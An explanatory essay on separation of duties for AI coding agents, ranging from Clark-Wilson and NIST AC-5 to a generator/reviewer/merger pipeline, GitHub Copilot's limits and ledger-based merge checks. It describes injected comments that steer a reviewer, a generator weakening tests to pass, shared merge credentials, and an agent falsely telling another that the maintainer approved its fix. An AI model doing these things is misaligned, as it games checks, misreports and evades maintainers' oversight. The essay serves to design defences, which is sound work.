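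*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* measured this weakness. With a monitor in place, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against one small Qwen model and 12 of 156 against a larger one. All 14 successes involved the same task, in which the attack falsified content without making a forbidden call. The model's behaviour determined how often attacks succeeded, but only among those the monitor could not block.

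More rigorous software still has this problem. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate with mathematical proofs about how its central functions apply its policy, but the proofs don't cover whether the policy or the data is right. The gate cannot enforce a requirement that the owner forgot to include. If an attacker has altered the company's address book, the gate can look up a recipient exactly as its rules require and approve a message to the wrong person.

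Purpose also depends on facts that an owner cannot list beforehand. *Kairos* argues that a monitor limited to yes or no must therefore either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. Its design can instead hold an effect back, by staging a change to a file before making it final or by delaying a message if the agent can continue without the reply. This allows more time for a decision, but someone or something still has to judge the content.

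The check outside the model will often be a person. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends asking for human approval when untrusted data has influenced a tool call, instead of basing that decision only on how dangerous the tool is. It also recommends a fixed limit on the number of approval requests. Without one, an attacker could hide a harmful request among many harmless ones and count on a tired approver to miss it.

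### Training as a second layer

The strictest position gives the model no part in enforcement. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They would have a policy engine refuse every tool call that no rule permits. They would also limit database queries to the records that the user may see, so the model never receives the other records and cannot be talked into revealing them.

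AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* is slightly less strict. It recommends starting with fixed controls outside the model and complementing them with classifiers, small models that inspect prompts and responses. It also says that specialised agents might one day replace some of the fixed controls, because people find complex rules hard to manage. AWS sells products that enforce such rules, but the technical argument does not depend on that.

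The strict position is convincing for limits on dangerous actions, but it leaves open how an agent should behave within those limits, where training can help. The agent in a ToolPrivBench scenario had access to all six tools, so a gate that checked only permissions would have allowed the administrator's override. The owner could remove the override, but some other task may need it. A gate could also require the agent to try the ordinary tools first, but it could not tell in general whether one of them would have been enough. Yang and colleagues knew that one was enough only because they had built the scenarios that way.

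They therefore trained models to make this choice better. The models first learned from 1,994 examples that compared the tools' privileges and told a temporary error apart from a real inability to do the task. They then practised on new scenarios and received scores:

- 1 for completing the task with weaker tools alone
- 0.3 for using a stronger tool only after trying all the weaker ones
- −1 for using a stronger tool before that

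The training also included small adjustments for efficiency. With training, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9 per cent to 27.02 per cent. The rate after training was 39.71 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 18.93 per cent for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. The models kept at least 95.8 per cent of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

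The training scenarios were new, but as in the test, a weaker tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. Part of the improvement may therefore be a habit of retrying, which would help less when a tool is down for hours. Even in the best result, the agent still used a powerful tool unnecessarily in nearly one scenario in five, which is far too often for training to serve as the limit on what an agent can do. Training is still valuable as a second layer because, when an owner has to leave a powerful tool available, an agent that uses it less often gives mistakes and injections fewer chances to do serious damage.

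*AgentBouncer* (2026) goes further and lets a language model make some of the access decisions. It checks the requests that running programs make to the operating system, which exposes actions hidden inside a script. A fixed profile settles the cases it covers, and the model decides the rest by judging whether an access is necessary and safe for the task. Unforeseen requests are therefore not all refused, but the model's decisions again have an error rate. To save time, the system also stores these decisions and can extend permission for one file to everything in a folder above it. Under the 1975 principle of complete mediation, reusing earlier decisions calls for scepticism. One mistaken approval could open a whole folder for the rest of the agent's run.

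## What separation of duties requires

A policy gate can confirm that a payment follows the rules even if the goods on the invoice never arrived. Firms had this problem with their own clerks long before they had computers, and they used separation of duties to address it. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought this practice into computer security. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, with the findings of a workshop where 38 specialists tested its ideas.

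### Buying and paying

Clark and Wilson split a purchase into four steps: ordering the goods, recording their arrival, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. An employee who can take all four steps alone can order from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery that never happened and pay an invoice he wrote himself. The books would still balance, so only a check of the stockroom would reveal the fraud, and the computer can't make that check.

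Clark and Wilson's remedy is to have a different person perform each step. The person who records deliveries sees the loading bay and the person who records invoices sees the supplier's paperwork, so a false record at one step should conflict with a true record at another. This works only if each person has their own evidence. A payment clerk who sees only the buyer's summary can do little to check it.

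In Clark and Wilson's model, nobody edits important records directly. Staff use approved programs that keep the records consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by matching every debit with a credit. The model's most basic rule of separation is that a person who may create or certify such a program may not run it, at least on live data. A programmer who could do both could remove the check that goods have arrived and then submit a false invoice. The rule is weaker against a programmer who hides a line that diverts money whenever an honest clerk runs the program, which is a good reason to have someone else certify it.

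Separation fails if the people involved conspire. Clark and Wilson noted that auditors customarily assume no collusion, but thought the method had still proved very effective against fraud. They also suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that a conspiracy would escape detection only by chance. If ten clerks can authorise payments and one is the buyer's accomplice, random assignment gives the accomplice a given false order one time in ten, and three in a row one time in 1,000. Otherwise, an honest clerk sees the papers for at least one of the orders. The buyer must not learn the clerk's name while he can still withdraw the order, or he could keep resubmitting it until his accomplice was assigned.

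### Three ideas that resemble it

Separation of privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule, sets two conditions on one action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a version called dual authorization in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Two authorised people must approve a command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating this duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and warns that requiring two approvals can be risky when safety depends on an immediate response. Unlike the warehouse and invoice clerks, the two approvers can do the same work and see the same evidence.

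Privilege separation means splitting a program into parts with different permissions. A payments program might read suppliers' invoices in a component that cannot reach the bank, so that a malicious file can't move money directly. CaMeL applies the same idea by separating a privileged model from a quarantined one. NIST lists a similar technique, separate processing domains, under least privilege. Privilege separation limits the damage from a flaw or a hostile input, but it doesn't stop a dishonest clerk who operates the whole program.

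Plain division of labour only spreads the work. If one clerk handles suppliers from A to M and another handles the rest, each can still order, confirm and pay for a fictitious delivery from one of their own suppliers.

### Counting the people

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, turned the principle into a condition that software can check. A task needs n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and the policy sets a number k, with 1 < k ≤ n. The system is safe if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions. In symbols, for every choice of users u₁ to uₖ₋₁,

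perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

For the purchase, Li and colleagues think that four separate people may be more than a firm needs, since the buyer could reasonably record the invoice too. They set two policies instead. Completing all four steps must take at least three people (k = 3, n = 4), and no one person may both order and pay (k = 2, n = 2). They then test a company with these staff:

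| Person | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | Confirm goods, authorise payment |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | Record invoice, order |
| Carl | Engineering | Order |

The company meets the second policy because only Alice can pay and she cannot order. It fails the first because Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions. Bob could order from a fake supplier and record its invoice, and Alice could confirm the delivery and pay.

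Moving the Warehouse role from Alice to Carl fixes this. Alice and Bob then cannot confirm goods, Alice and Carl cannot record an invoice, and Bob and Carl cannot pay, so all three would have to collude to commit fraud.

### How hard the condition is to check

Three employees make only three pairs, but Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. A straightforward check of a three-person policy there would cover about 800 million pairs, and a four-person policy would involve about 10.7 trillion groups of three. They prove that the general problem is coNP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once the group that causes it is identified, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that no such group exists. The difficulty grows with k, the number of people the policy requires. For k = 2, the software only has to check each user once.

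Most companies therefore use mutually exclusive roles, which one person may not hold together. Checking them is fast for any number of users, because the software examines one person's roles at a time. In Li and colleagues' purchasing example, no one may hold more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles, or combine Finance with Engineering or Quality. These exclusions enforce both policies no matter who joins the company.

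It is harder to check whether a given list of exclusions enforces the policy. If the company had excluded only Finance with Engineering, a member of Finance could also have joined Quality, which can place orders, and then both placed an order and paid for it. Kuhn had warned of this problem in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, and proved that exclusion is sufficient if no permission in an exclusive role also belongs to any other role. Li and colleagues show that without such a restriction, checking that a list enforces the policy is again coNP-complete, even when every exclusion covers just two roles and the policy requires just two people.

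Exclusive roles still have a practical advantage, because the company has to repeat the hard verification only when it changes what the roles may do, whereas it has to run a direct check every time somebody gets a new role. The verification also depends on the number of roles, which is usually far smaller than the number of users, and Li and colleagues show how to do it with existing solvers that work well on most cases. They consider it even more promising to generate the exclusions from the policy, so that nobody has to verify them.

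Exclusions can be stricter than the policy requires. Suppose Dana takes both Warehouse and Accounting, Alice keeps only Finance, and Carl remains in Engineering. A false purchase would still need all three of them, but the exclusions forbid Dana's combination. This may be a bigger problem for a small firm than for a bank, because a small firm has fewer people to assign to these roles.

Kuhn also showed that if any two roles are exclusive, no role can contain all the others. Exclusive roles are therefore incompatible with the all-powerful administrator account common on computers. If a company keeps such an account, whoever controls it can complete every task alone, regardless of which roles the company lists as exclusive.

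Requiring a minimum number of people also doesn't ensure that they are qualified. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) proposes a notation that combines the number of people with their roles, such as "either a manager or two different clerks". In one example, issuing a cheque takes two clerks plus approvals with a total weight of 3, where a manager has a weight of 2 and a supervisor 1. If approvers may also act as clerks, the smallest possible team is two people who are each both manager and clerk. A rule that required only two people would let two clerks issue the cheque without approval.

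### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Static separation takes effect when an administrator assigns permissions. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* uses payroll as an example, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. The company bars anyone from holding both roles, and the restriction covers every paycheck.

Dynamic separation takes effect when somebody acts. Under the two-person rule, any authorised user can approve an operation first, and any other authorised user can approve it second. Both hold the same permission, so the software cannot detect a violation from a table of permissions and has to compare the two names when the second person approves. This suits small teams, because the same member can approve first for one operation and second for another.

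History-based separation is a dynamic form that depends on who performed the earlier steps of a task. Li and colleagues describe a case that static rules miss. Bob places an order for goods, and the company then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments. He has never held both permissions at once, but he can now pay for his own order. A system that keeps a history of each order can refuse him that one payment and allow the rest. The company could also close all of Bob's open orders before changing his permissions, which needs no history but interrupts work. An agent that keeps private notes in its context after losing access to them causes a similar problem, because in both cases the current permissions don't show what happened earlier.

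The word "dynamic" also has another, confusing meaning. In the American standard for role-based access, dynamic separation only prevents a user from activating two exclusive roles in the same session. Li and colleagues object that this does not enforce separation of duties, because a user can sign in as a buyer, place an order, sign out, and sign in again to pay for it. They regard the session rule as a form of least privilege, which seems right, since it limits what a user can do at once but doesn't require a second person. Kuhn saw some use for the rule in organisations that cannot divide permissions rigidly among their staff.

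### The current NIST control

Control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that require separation, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation. It explains that the control addresses abuse of authorised privileges and "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". NIST does not claim that the control reduces the risk when people collude, a limit that Clark and Wilson also accepted. NIST left AC-5 unchanged in its August 2025 update, and its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), updated in July 2026, lists no later release.

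NIST's own example is that the security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. Otherwise an administrator could give himself a permission, use it and delete the evidence. NIST also tells organisations to consider all their systems together, because violations can span several of them. Alice might hold only the ordering permission in the purchasing system and only the payment permission in the bank's portal. Each system would look safe by itself, so checking Li and colleagues' condition requires combining her permissions from both.

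NIST suggests dividing functions "among different individuals or roles". Dividing them by role gives no protection if one person holds both roles, so an organisation that does this also needs exclusions like those for Finance and Quality. The control concerns people, and NIST's guidance for agents is at an early stage. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (US agencies now have to use this term for AI) still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases.

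### Why it works among people

The formal condition counts users and permissions. It reduces fraud and error in a firm because of further facts about the people behind the user names, which may not hold for agents:

1. **The users are distinct persons.** A clerk with two logins can satisfy a two-person policy alone. NIST therefore relies on account management and identity checks, as well as access rules, to enforce AC-5.

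2. **They have separate interests.** The buyer profits from a false order and the warehouse clerk normally does not, so the clerk has no reason to confirm a delivery that never came. This is less true if the two are married, or if both earn a bonus when the purchase goes through.

3. **Recruiting an accomplice is costly and dangerous.** The buyer has to share the money and reveal the plan to someone who may report it. If one colleague in five would agree, independently of the others, a buyer who needs two accomplices succeeds with the first two he asks only one time in 25. Each refusal leaves a witness. This is the practical reason for a higher k.

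4. **Their errors seldom coincide.** Suppose the warehouse clerk and the payment clerk each overlook one false delivery in 20. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook the same one about one time in 400. If both rely on the same misleading delivery note, the rate can be as high as one in 20, and the second clerk adds nothing. For software, NIST has a specific idea of independence. In its control on redundant content filters, two filters count as independent if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes, for example two image filters built on different vendors' libraries.

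5. **The firm can punish them.** Clark and Wilson's model requires a log of every operation, and Donn Parker and Peter Neumann explain in their summary of the workshop that its purpose is to assign responsibility after the fact. An employee whose name is in the log can lose a job or go to prison, and knows this before agreeing to help. Punishment does less about honest mistakes, since a clerk who believes that the goods arrived sees nothing to fear.

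## Dividing a code pipeline between generator, reviewer and merger

A software project can give each step of a code change to a different party. Suppose an outsider files an issue in the project's public repository, reporting that exported calendars show every event a day late. The generator is the agent that writes the fix, the reviewer then reviews it, and the merger merges it into the codebase. If one agent did all three steps, a single sentence injected into the issue could put hostile code on users' computers.

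### What each role may do

The calendar fix goes through the pipeline like this:

1. The generator reads the issue and the code, finds the mistake in a function that converts time zones, and pushes a correction and a new test to its own branch.
2. A test runner builds that branch and runs the tests in a sandbox that contains no credentials.
3. The reviewer reads the change, the issue and the test results, and records a verdict of "approve", "reject" or "unclear".
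4. The merger compares the verdict with the branch. If everything matches, it puts the change into the protected branch.

| Role | May read | May write | Must never touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The issue, the code, the tests and its own test results | Its own branch | The protected branch, the verdict, the merge credential |
| Test runner | The branch under test and the project's existing tests | Test results | Any branch, any credential |
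| Reviewer | The change, the issue and the test results | One verdict on one version of the change | Any branch, the merge credential |
| Merger | The verdict, the test results, the merge policy and a digest of the change | The protected branch | The verdict, the policy, the text of issues and comments |

The reviewer is allowed to write only a verdict because it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) use the same precaution in a system they built at Amazon for running agents. In one of their patterns, a model with no permissions reads an untrusted page and answers a single question, and ordinary code converts its reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". A hostile page can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent that acts. The protection is weaker for a code reviewer than you might expect from that number, because an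 attacker needs only an "approve" verdict to get a bad change merged.

The merger should be ordinary code because it only compares a few values and makes one API call, which requires no judgement. If it were a language model that read the description of the change, text from an outsider could influence the only component that holds the merge credential. But ordinary code can't resolve a conflict between two changes to the same lines, so it has to send the change back to the generator, and the reviewer has to assess the new version.

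### Why writing and approving add up to merging

The pipeline uses three permissions: writing a change (w), approving it (a) and merging it (m). An obvious rule is that no party may hold all three, which is the k-of-n condition with k = 2 and n = 3. Suppose the maintainer gives one agent permission to write and approve, and leaves merging to the merger. A check of the permissions finds no violation. But the agent can write a back door and approve it, and the merger will then merge it, because merging approved changes is its job:

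permissions(agent) = {w, a}

effective authority(agent) = {w, a, m}

A merger that merges every approved change doesn't count as a second party, because whoever approves a change can effectively merge it. Separation of duties therefore has to apply to effective authority, so no party may both write and approve the same change. An agent may still write one change and review another, as long as the merger checks that each change's writer and reviewer are different.

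Combining either of the other two pairs of roles is also dangerous. An agent that can both write and merge code can skip the approval. A reviewer with the merge credential can usually push its own code to the protected branch.

The merger's credential alone is enough to change the released code. Only the merger's program limits how it uses that credential, so anyone who can edit the program can in effect merge code. The program should therefore be short enough for people to inspect, and no other role should be able to change it.

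### Who may edit the tests and the rules

A generator that cannot approve anything can still influence the outcome by editing files that the reviewer and merger depend on. The generator may propose edits to these files, but someone else has to accept them before they affect how its work is judged. Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever certifies a program may not run it suggests this remedy.

| File | Who may change it | Version used to judge the calendar fix |
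|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | A maintainer (the generator may add new tests) | The protected branch's, plus any new tests |
| Build configuration | A maintainer | The protected branch's |
| Reviewer's instructions | A maintainer | The protected branch's |
| Merge policy | One maintainer, with another's approval | The version in force when the merge process began |

Tests are the most awkward case because a correct fix sometimes requires changing an old one. If a developer wrote the calendar test by copying the program's faulty output, the test expects the wrong date. The correct fix then fails the test, and the pipeline blocks the fix until a maintainer reviews it. This false denial is probably worthwhile, since a generator that can rewrite old tests can make almost any change pass.

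The build configuration matters because it determines which commands run and with which credentials. Git also runs scripts called hooks automatically, for example whenever a developer records a change. According to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, a November 2026 update to GitHub's command-line agent keeps Git's configuration and hooks read-only in certain repositories where sandboxed commands may otherwise write. Without such a limit, an agent could edit a hook that would then run outside the sandbox when a developer triggered it.

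GitHub's automated reviewer, Copilot code review, takes guidance from files in the repository, such as AGENTS.md and REVIEW.md. According to GitHub, it reads the copies in the branch under review so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. This is risky when the review helps decide whether code is merged, rather than only advising a person. The generator could add a line to AGENTS.md saying that time-zone code needs no scrutiny, and the reviewer would receive that line as guidance from the project.

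If a project can change its merge policy through the pipeline that the policy governs, a generator could propose a policy that requires no approval for small fixes and try to merge it under the new rules. Judging every change under the policy in force when the merge process began prevents this.

### What the merger checks

Before agents were common, a person who approved and merged a change on GitHub typically used the same login for both. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents separate the two steps, since the agent's process may hold the merge credential while a person reads the change in another application. The merge can then go ahead without the approval, and a log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version she saw.

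Their design gives the merger a record that it can check. Applied to the calendar fix, it works as follows:

1. When the merge process begins, a component called the transaction manager fixes the version of the merge policy. It also fixes which entries count in the ledger, a log that components can add to but not alter.
2. A validator examines the plan, a graph of the steps the run may take, and rejects it if any route leads to a merge without the required approval.
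3. The reviewer receives a fixed bundle of evidence, including the change, the test output and the project's policies.
4. The system adds the reviewer's decision to the ledger, with digests of the change and the evidence, the policy version and the reviewer's identity.
5. The merger compares this record with the merge it is about to make.

For a change c that took route p under policy version v, the core of the merge condition is a ledger record r such that

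digest(c) = r.digest, v = r.policy, r.gate ∈ gates(p), and r is unused

The first part requires approval of this exact content. If the reviewer corrected the change before approving it, the record holds digests of the original, the correction and the result, and only the result can merge. This prevents attacks like the one in Jing's tests, where an agent got approval for a file and then replaced it.

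The second part requires the reviewer to have decided under the policy version fixed at the start. If a maintainer has tightened the policy since an earlier approval, that approval is no longer enough.

The third part concerns the route the run took. If the policy lets documentation changes merge after an automatic check but sends code changes to a reviewer, a check passed on the documentation route cannot authorise a change that took the code route. The software that runs the steps records the route, or the validator reconstructs it from signed records, and the language model never reports it.

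The last part prevents one decision from authorising a second merge. If an identical change comes up again, the system may rely on the earlier approval, but it must write a new record that cites the original decision and check that the earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the current requirement.

npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, already uses a smaller version of the content check. In November 2026, according to Releasebot, GitHub began to let maintainers release a batch of npm packages with one approval, which covers only the exact packages and versions they saw. In the same month, GitHub fixed a fault in its command-line agent caused by matching approvals by name. If an MCP server had the same name as one of the agent's built-in permission types and a user approved that server's tools, the agent also treated built-in requests such as shell commands as approved. GitHub mentioned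 no attack that used the fault in its announcement.

### The evidence for Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design by trace reconstruction, converting records of past work into the form their ledger would have held. They used 271,035 records from three public datasets, including 33,056 changes that agents had written on GitHub. In all 252,386 cases with a stored artifact, replaying the record reproduced its digest. They also made 999 artificial plans, some of which lacked an approval or had the wrong kind. The validator accepted the sound plans and rejected all the faulty ones.

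These results suggest that the bookkeeping works. They give no evidence that the design would stop a hostile agent, because nobody attacked it or ran it in a live project. The design also assumes that the agent cannot reach the merge credential and that the merger, the ledger and the other trusted components work as intended. A valid record shows only that a reviewer approved the change, so a bad change with a proper approval still merges.

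In the replay of GitHub changes, reusing earlier approvals of identical changes would have avoided only 0.9 per cent of reviews, so nearly every code change would still need its own review. Adding a rule that merged documentation changes automatically raised the share to 8.5 per cent, and the human reviewer had decided differently in about 1 per cent of the skipped reviews.

Other automatic rules can be much worse. In a dataset of machine translations, one rule passed short, apparently low-risk passages, and its decisions differed from the recorded human decisions in about 63 per cent of the cases it added. The ledger identified the rule responsible, but only after the rule had made its decisions.

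The design has one decision-maker at each gate, so a project that requires two maintainers to approve a policy change would have to extend it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open how to ensure that several approvers are independent.

### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub sells a generator called Copilot cloud agent, which writes changes on request. As GitHub's documentation stood in June 2026, its main limits were close to those in the first table above:

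- The agent can push to only one branch.
- It cannot mark its own draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it. A person has to review and merge the change.
- The user who asked the agent for a pull request cannot approve it.
- Automated workflows don't run on the agent's changes until a user with write access has looked at the code and approved the run.

The argument against letting one party both write and approve code also applies to people. Developers cannot approve changes they requested from the agent, because they could otherwise write code through it and approve that code alone. The ban also covers automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event. GitHub attributes their work to the user who set them up, and that user cannot approve it. The rule names only the person who asked for the pull request, so a colleague who directs the agent by commenting on an existing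 pull request may still be able to approve the resulting code.

Administrators can loosen the limit on workflows. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that runs them immediately, because waiting for approval delays the test results. GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets. Restricting the agent to a single branch would then offer little protection, as in the earlier example of the build script. A test runner without credentials gives the agent quick results without this risk, but it cannot run tests that need access to a real service.

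In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval of a pull request towards the number of approvals a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and a careful administrator would exclude the tests, the workflows and the reviewer's instructions.

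Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatically requested reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. The September announcement doesn't settle whether Copilot may approve a change that Copilot wrote. If it may, and the repository requires one approval, a developer could request a change, let Copilot write and approve it, and then merge it. No second person would have read the code, even though the developer didn't approve their own request. A project can avoid this by requiring human approval for every change an agent wrote.

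Bindschaedler and colleagues add that GitHub's controls tie an approval to the state of the change, but not to the policy version, the evidence the reviewer saw or the route the run took. This is probably a minor weakness for a small project with a stable policy, but it matters more where automatic rules decide which changes a person sees.

### Keeping the writer from running the code

GitHub holds back workflows because writing a program and running it are separate powers. L3M, short for "Lean + Large Language Models", makes this separation a general rule. Lean is a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. Eisenach and colleagues model the rule on the memory protection described earlier. A writer can edit a file but not run it. A gate approves the file's exact contents by digest, and an executor runs only those contents and cannot change them.

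In one simple example, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a person can approve it for use. The approval covers the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. If the agent then changes any of these, the approval lapses and the build won't start.

A more elaborate pattern divides the work between two agents. The builder downloads public components with network access, then compiles the private source code offline. The runner receives a read-only copy of the finished program and runs it offline, with one new folder for output. An injected instruction can make the builder produce a malicious program, but that program runs only if the parent agent passes it to the runner. The builder also needs a sandbox, because build scripts and compiler extensions execute code during compilation.

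Applying this rule strictly to the calendar fix would prevent the tests from running until somebody approved the code, but the reviewer wants the test results before deciding. The project can meet both aims with two approvals. A light or standing approval lets the code run in a sandbox without credentials. A later, full approval lets it into the protected branch, after which it may run on users' computers.

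L3M builds in some divisions, such as the rules that no agent can extend its own permissions and that only a person can approve a Makefile. The division between builder and runner is optional, so a user can give both jobs to one agent. Eisenach and colleagues give mathematical proofs for many individual checks but argue informally that the checks work together. They also let a second model review risky calls and describe that review as "defence in depth, not a boundary".

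### Four ways the division can fail

Ordinary code can detect a shared credential or a change made after approval because both leave a mismatch in the merger's records. Hidden instructions and weakened tests are harder to catch because those records look the same as for a legitimate change.

#### A shared credential

If the maintainer runs the generator and the merger on one computer and keeps the merge token where both can read it, the generator can merge its own branch without a verdict from the reviewer. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this exposure is common with coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, which restrict access to files and the network but typically run terminal commands that can reach the user's own credentials.

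The sign of a bypass is a merge with no approval in the ledger. The repository's history may not reveal it, because merges made with a shared token appear under the same name whichever role made them. The maintainer has to check every merge against the ledger, and by then the code is already in the protected branch. It is safer to give the merger a short-lived token that works for only one version of one change, or to put a proxy in front of GitHub that forwards merge calls only when a valid record exists.

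#### A change made after approval

The reviewer approves the calendar fix, and the generator then pushes another commit, perhaps only to correct a typo. The digest no longer matches, so the merger refuses to merge the change. On GitHub, a new commit cancels Copilot's approval just as it cancels a person's. The change may then wait for another review, because Copilot doesn't review new commits automatically unless the project has turned that on.

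The protected branch can also change while the fix waits. If another developer's change to the time-zone code merges first, nobody has reviewed or tested the combined code, even though the generator's branch hasn't changed. The merger can detect this if the digest covers the whole program as it will be after the merge.

With that stricter check, if ten changes are waiting and each merge cancels the other approvals, the reviewer may have to give 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 verdicts instead of 10. A project could reduce the number by rerunning the tests on every combination and asking for a new verdict only when the changes touch the same files, but it would then miss some conflicts between changes to different files.

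#### Instructions to the reviewer

An issue containing injected instructions might lead the generator to add a code comment that says the security team has already cleared this function and reviewers should approve it. If the reviewer follows the comment, it issues a genuine approval. The merger then merges the change, because the content matches the approval, the policy is current, the route is correct and the approval is unused.

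An attempt to instruct the reviewer appears only in the change itself, as a comment addressed to the reviewer or an edit to an instruction file. If the reviewer reads its instruction files from the protected branch, the edit can't affect the review. The comment is still a risk because the reviewer has to read the code to judge it. GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from issues before its cloud agent sees them, but ordinary code comments are visible. A project could have the reviewer also judge a copy without comments, and send any disagreement between the two reviews to a person. Attackers could respond by putting instructions in variable names or in text that the program displays.

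#### Weakened tests

The generator may fail to find why the code returns a date one day late, and instead change the existing test to accept that date. All the tests then pass. The sign of this is a change to an existing test in the same branch as the fix, and running the protected branch's tests on the new code exposes the fault.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classified 50 published designs for running coding agents in repeated cycles. The main check was a deterministic test or fixed rule in 35 of them and a model's opinion in 11. Where the main check is a test, a generator that can edit the test can defeat the check without having to persuade a reviewer.

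Work on mathematical proofs offers some evidence that models make their own tasks easier, and a remedy. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) uses agents to translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean and check them there. An agent could succeed too easily by proving a narrower statement than the one in the paper, so one agent writes the formal statement and another compares it with the paper before any agent tries to prove it. The system then stores a fingerprint of the statement so that a later change would be visible.

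When She and Wang gave the same papers directly to the same model, some of the statements it reported as proved were narrower than the originals. None of their system's verdicts went beyond the Lean evidence. The comparison is modest evidence because they evaluated their own system on a handful of papers, and it covers proofs rather than ordinary software.

The calendar project could work in the same order. Before the generator starts, a different agent would write a test from the issue, and a maintainer would check that the test matches the reported fault. The merger would store the test's digest and accept a fix only if the test failed on the old code and passed on the new.

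## Who counts as a second party

The merger in the calendar project refuses a change if the same agent wrote and approved it. But a maintainer can start two sessions of one model, call one "generator" and the other "reviewer", and have a change written and approved within minutes. Different names alone do not make the sessions separate principals. Under the 1975 definition, a principal holds permissions and is accountable for how it uses them. A second clerk in a firm also has separate evidence and separate interests. It is therefore useful to ask whether any pair shares a context (the text each has read), a credential, an accountable owner and an interest in the outcome.

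### From one session to two owners

| Arrangement | Context | Credential | Accountability | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts to one model in one session | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Two sessions with one credential | Separate | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Two credentials with one owner | Separate | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Two models with two owners | Separate | Separate | Separate | Usually separate |
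| An agent and the person who launched it | Partly separate | Separate if the agent has its own | Rests with the person | Mostly shared |

A model that writes a fix and then reviews it in the same session does not count as a second party, even if each step has its own prompt. During the review, the model's input still contains everything it read while writing, including any hidden instructions. It may notice a mistake, but an attacker who steered the writing can also steer the review.

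A second session starts without the generator's conversation, so it doesn't inherit the generator's reasoning or the pages it visited. But if both sessions use the same credential, each can do whatever the other can, and whoever merges the change can't check that the writer and the reviewer are different.

Because the two agents have separate credentials, a generator taken over by a prompt injection still cannot approve its own change. But the owner can edit both agents' instructions, so the arrangement gives no protection against a dishonest owner.

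Two agents come closest to the two clerks when they have different owners. For example, a company that sells the calendar as part of its own product might run the reviewer. It would have to answer to its customers for a bad approval, so it would have a reason to refuse one. Buying models from two suppliers doesn't create that incentive if one maintainer runs both. Even with separate owners, the models may still make the same mistakes.

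Whether the person who launched an agent counts as a second party depends on the danger. The person usually does if the agent has been hijacked, because they have not followed the injected instruction and would suffer from the result. But if the person is dishonest, the agent is no check on them, because it does what they ask. GitHub addresses this case by barring developers from approving changes they requested from its agent. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that if an agent uses an employee's login, a log may show the employee's account without showing whether the employee or the agent acted.

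Surapani and colleagues use "principal" more broadly, to include users, operators, agents, sub-agents and even tools if their identity or authority matters to a call. This definition helps with tracing a call, but it makes counting principals a poor test of separation, because a firm cannot sue or dismiss a sub-agent. They also require every action to be traceable to a human. A stricter test would count the people accountable for the agents, after tracing each agent to one of them.

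### How an agent can approve its own work

Jing cites an industry analysis which warns that people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other." In the calendar project, it could happen like this:

1. The maintainer gives the generator no permission to approve, but lets it send work to other agents.
2. The generator sends its fix to the reviewer with a message saying that the maintainer has checked it and wants an approval recorded.
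3. The reviewer approves the fix under its own credential.
4. The merger finds two names and two credentials, and merges the fix.

The generator therefore has approval authority in effect. Even without an attacker, an agent that puts too much weight on finishing might send such a message unprompted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the receiving agent is easy to mislead. In auto mode, a classifier approves the coding agent's actions instead of the user. When one agent delegates to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the handoff, while it is still clear that an agent chose the task, and again when the results come back, in case a prompt injection took over the sub-agent while it was working. The first check can refuse the handoff, but the second only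 adds a warning.

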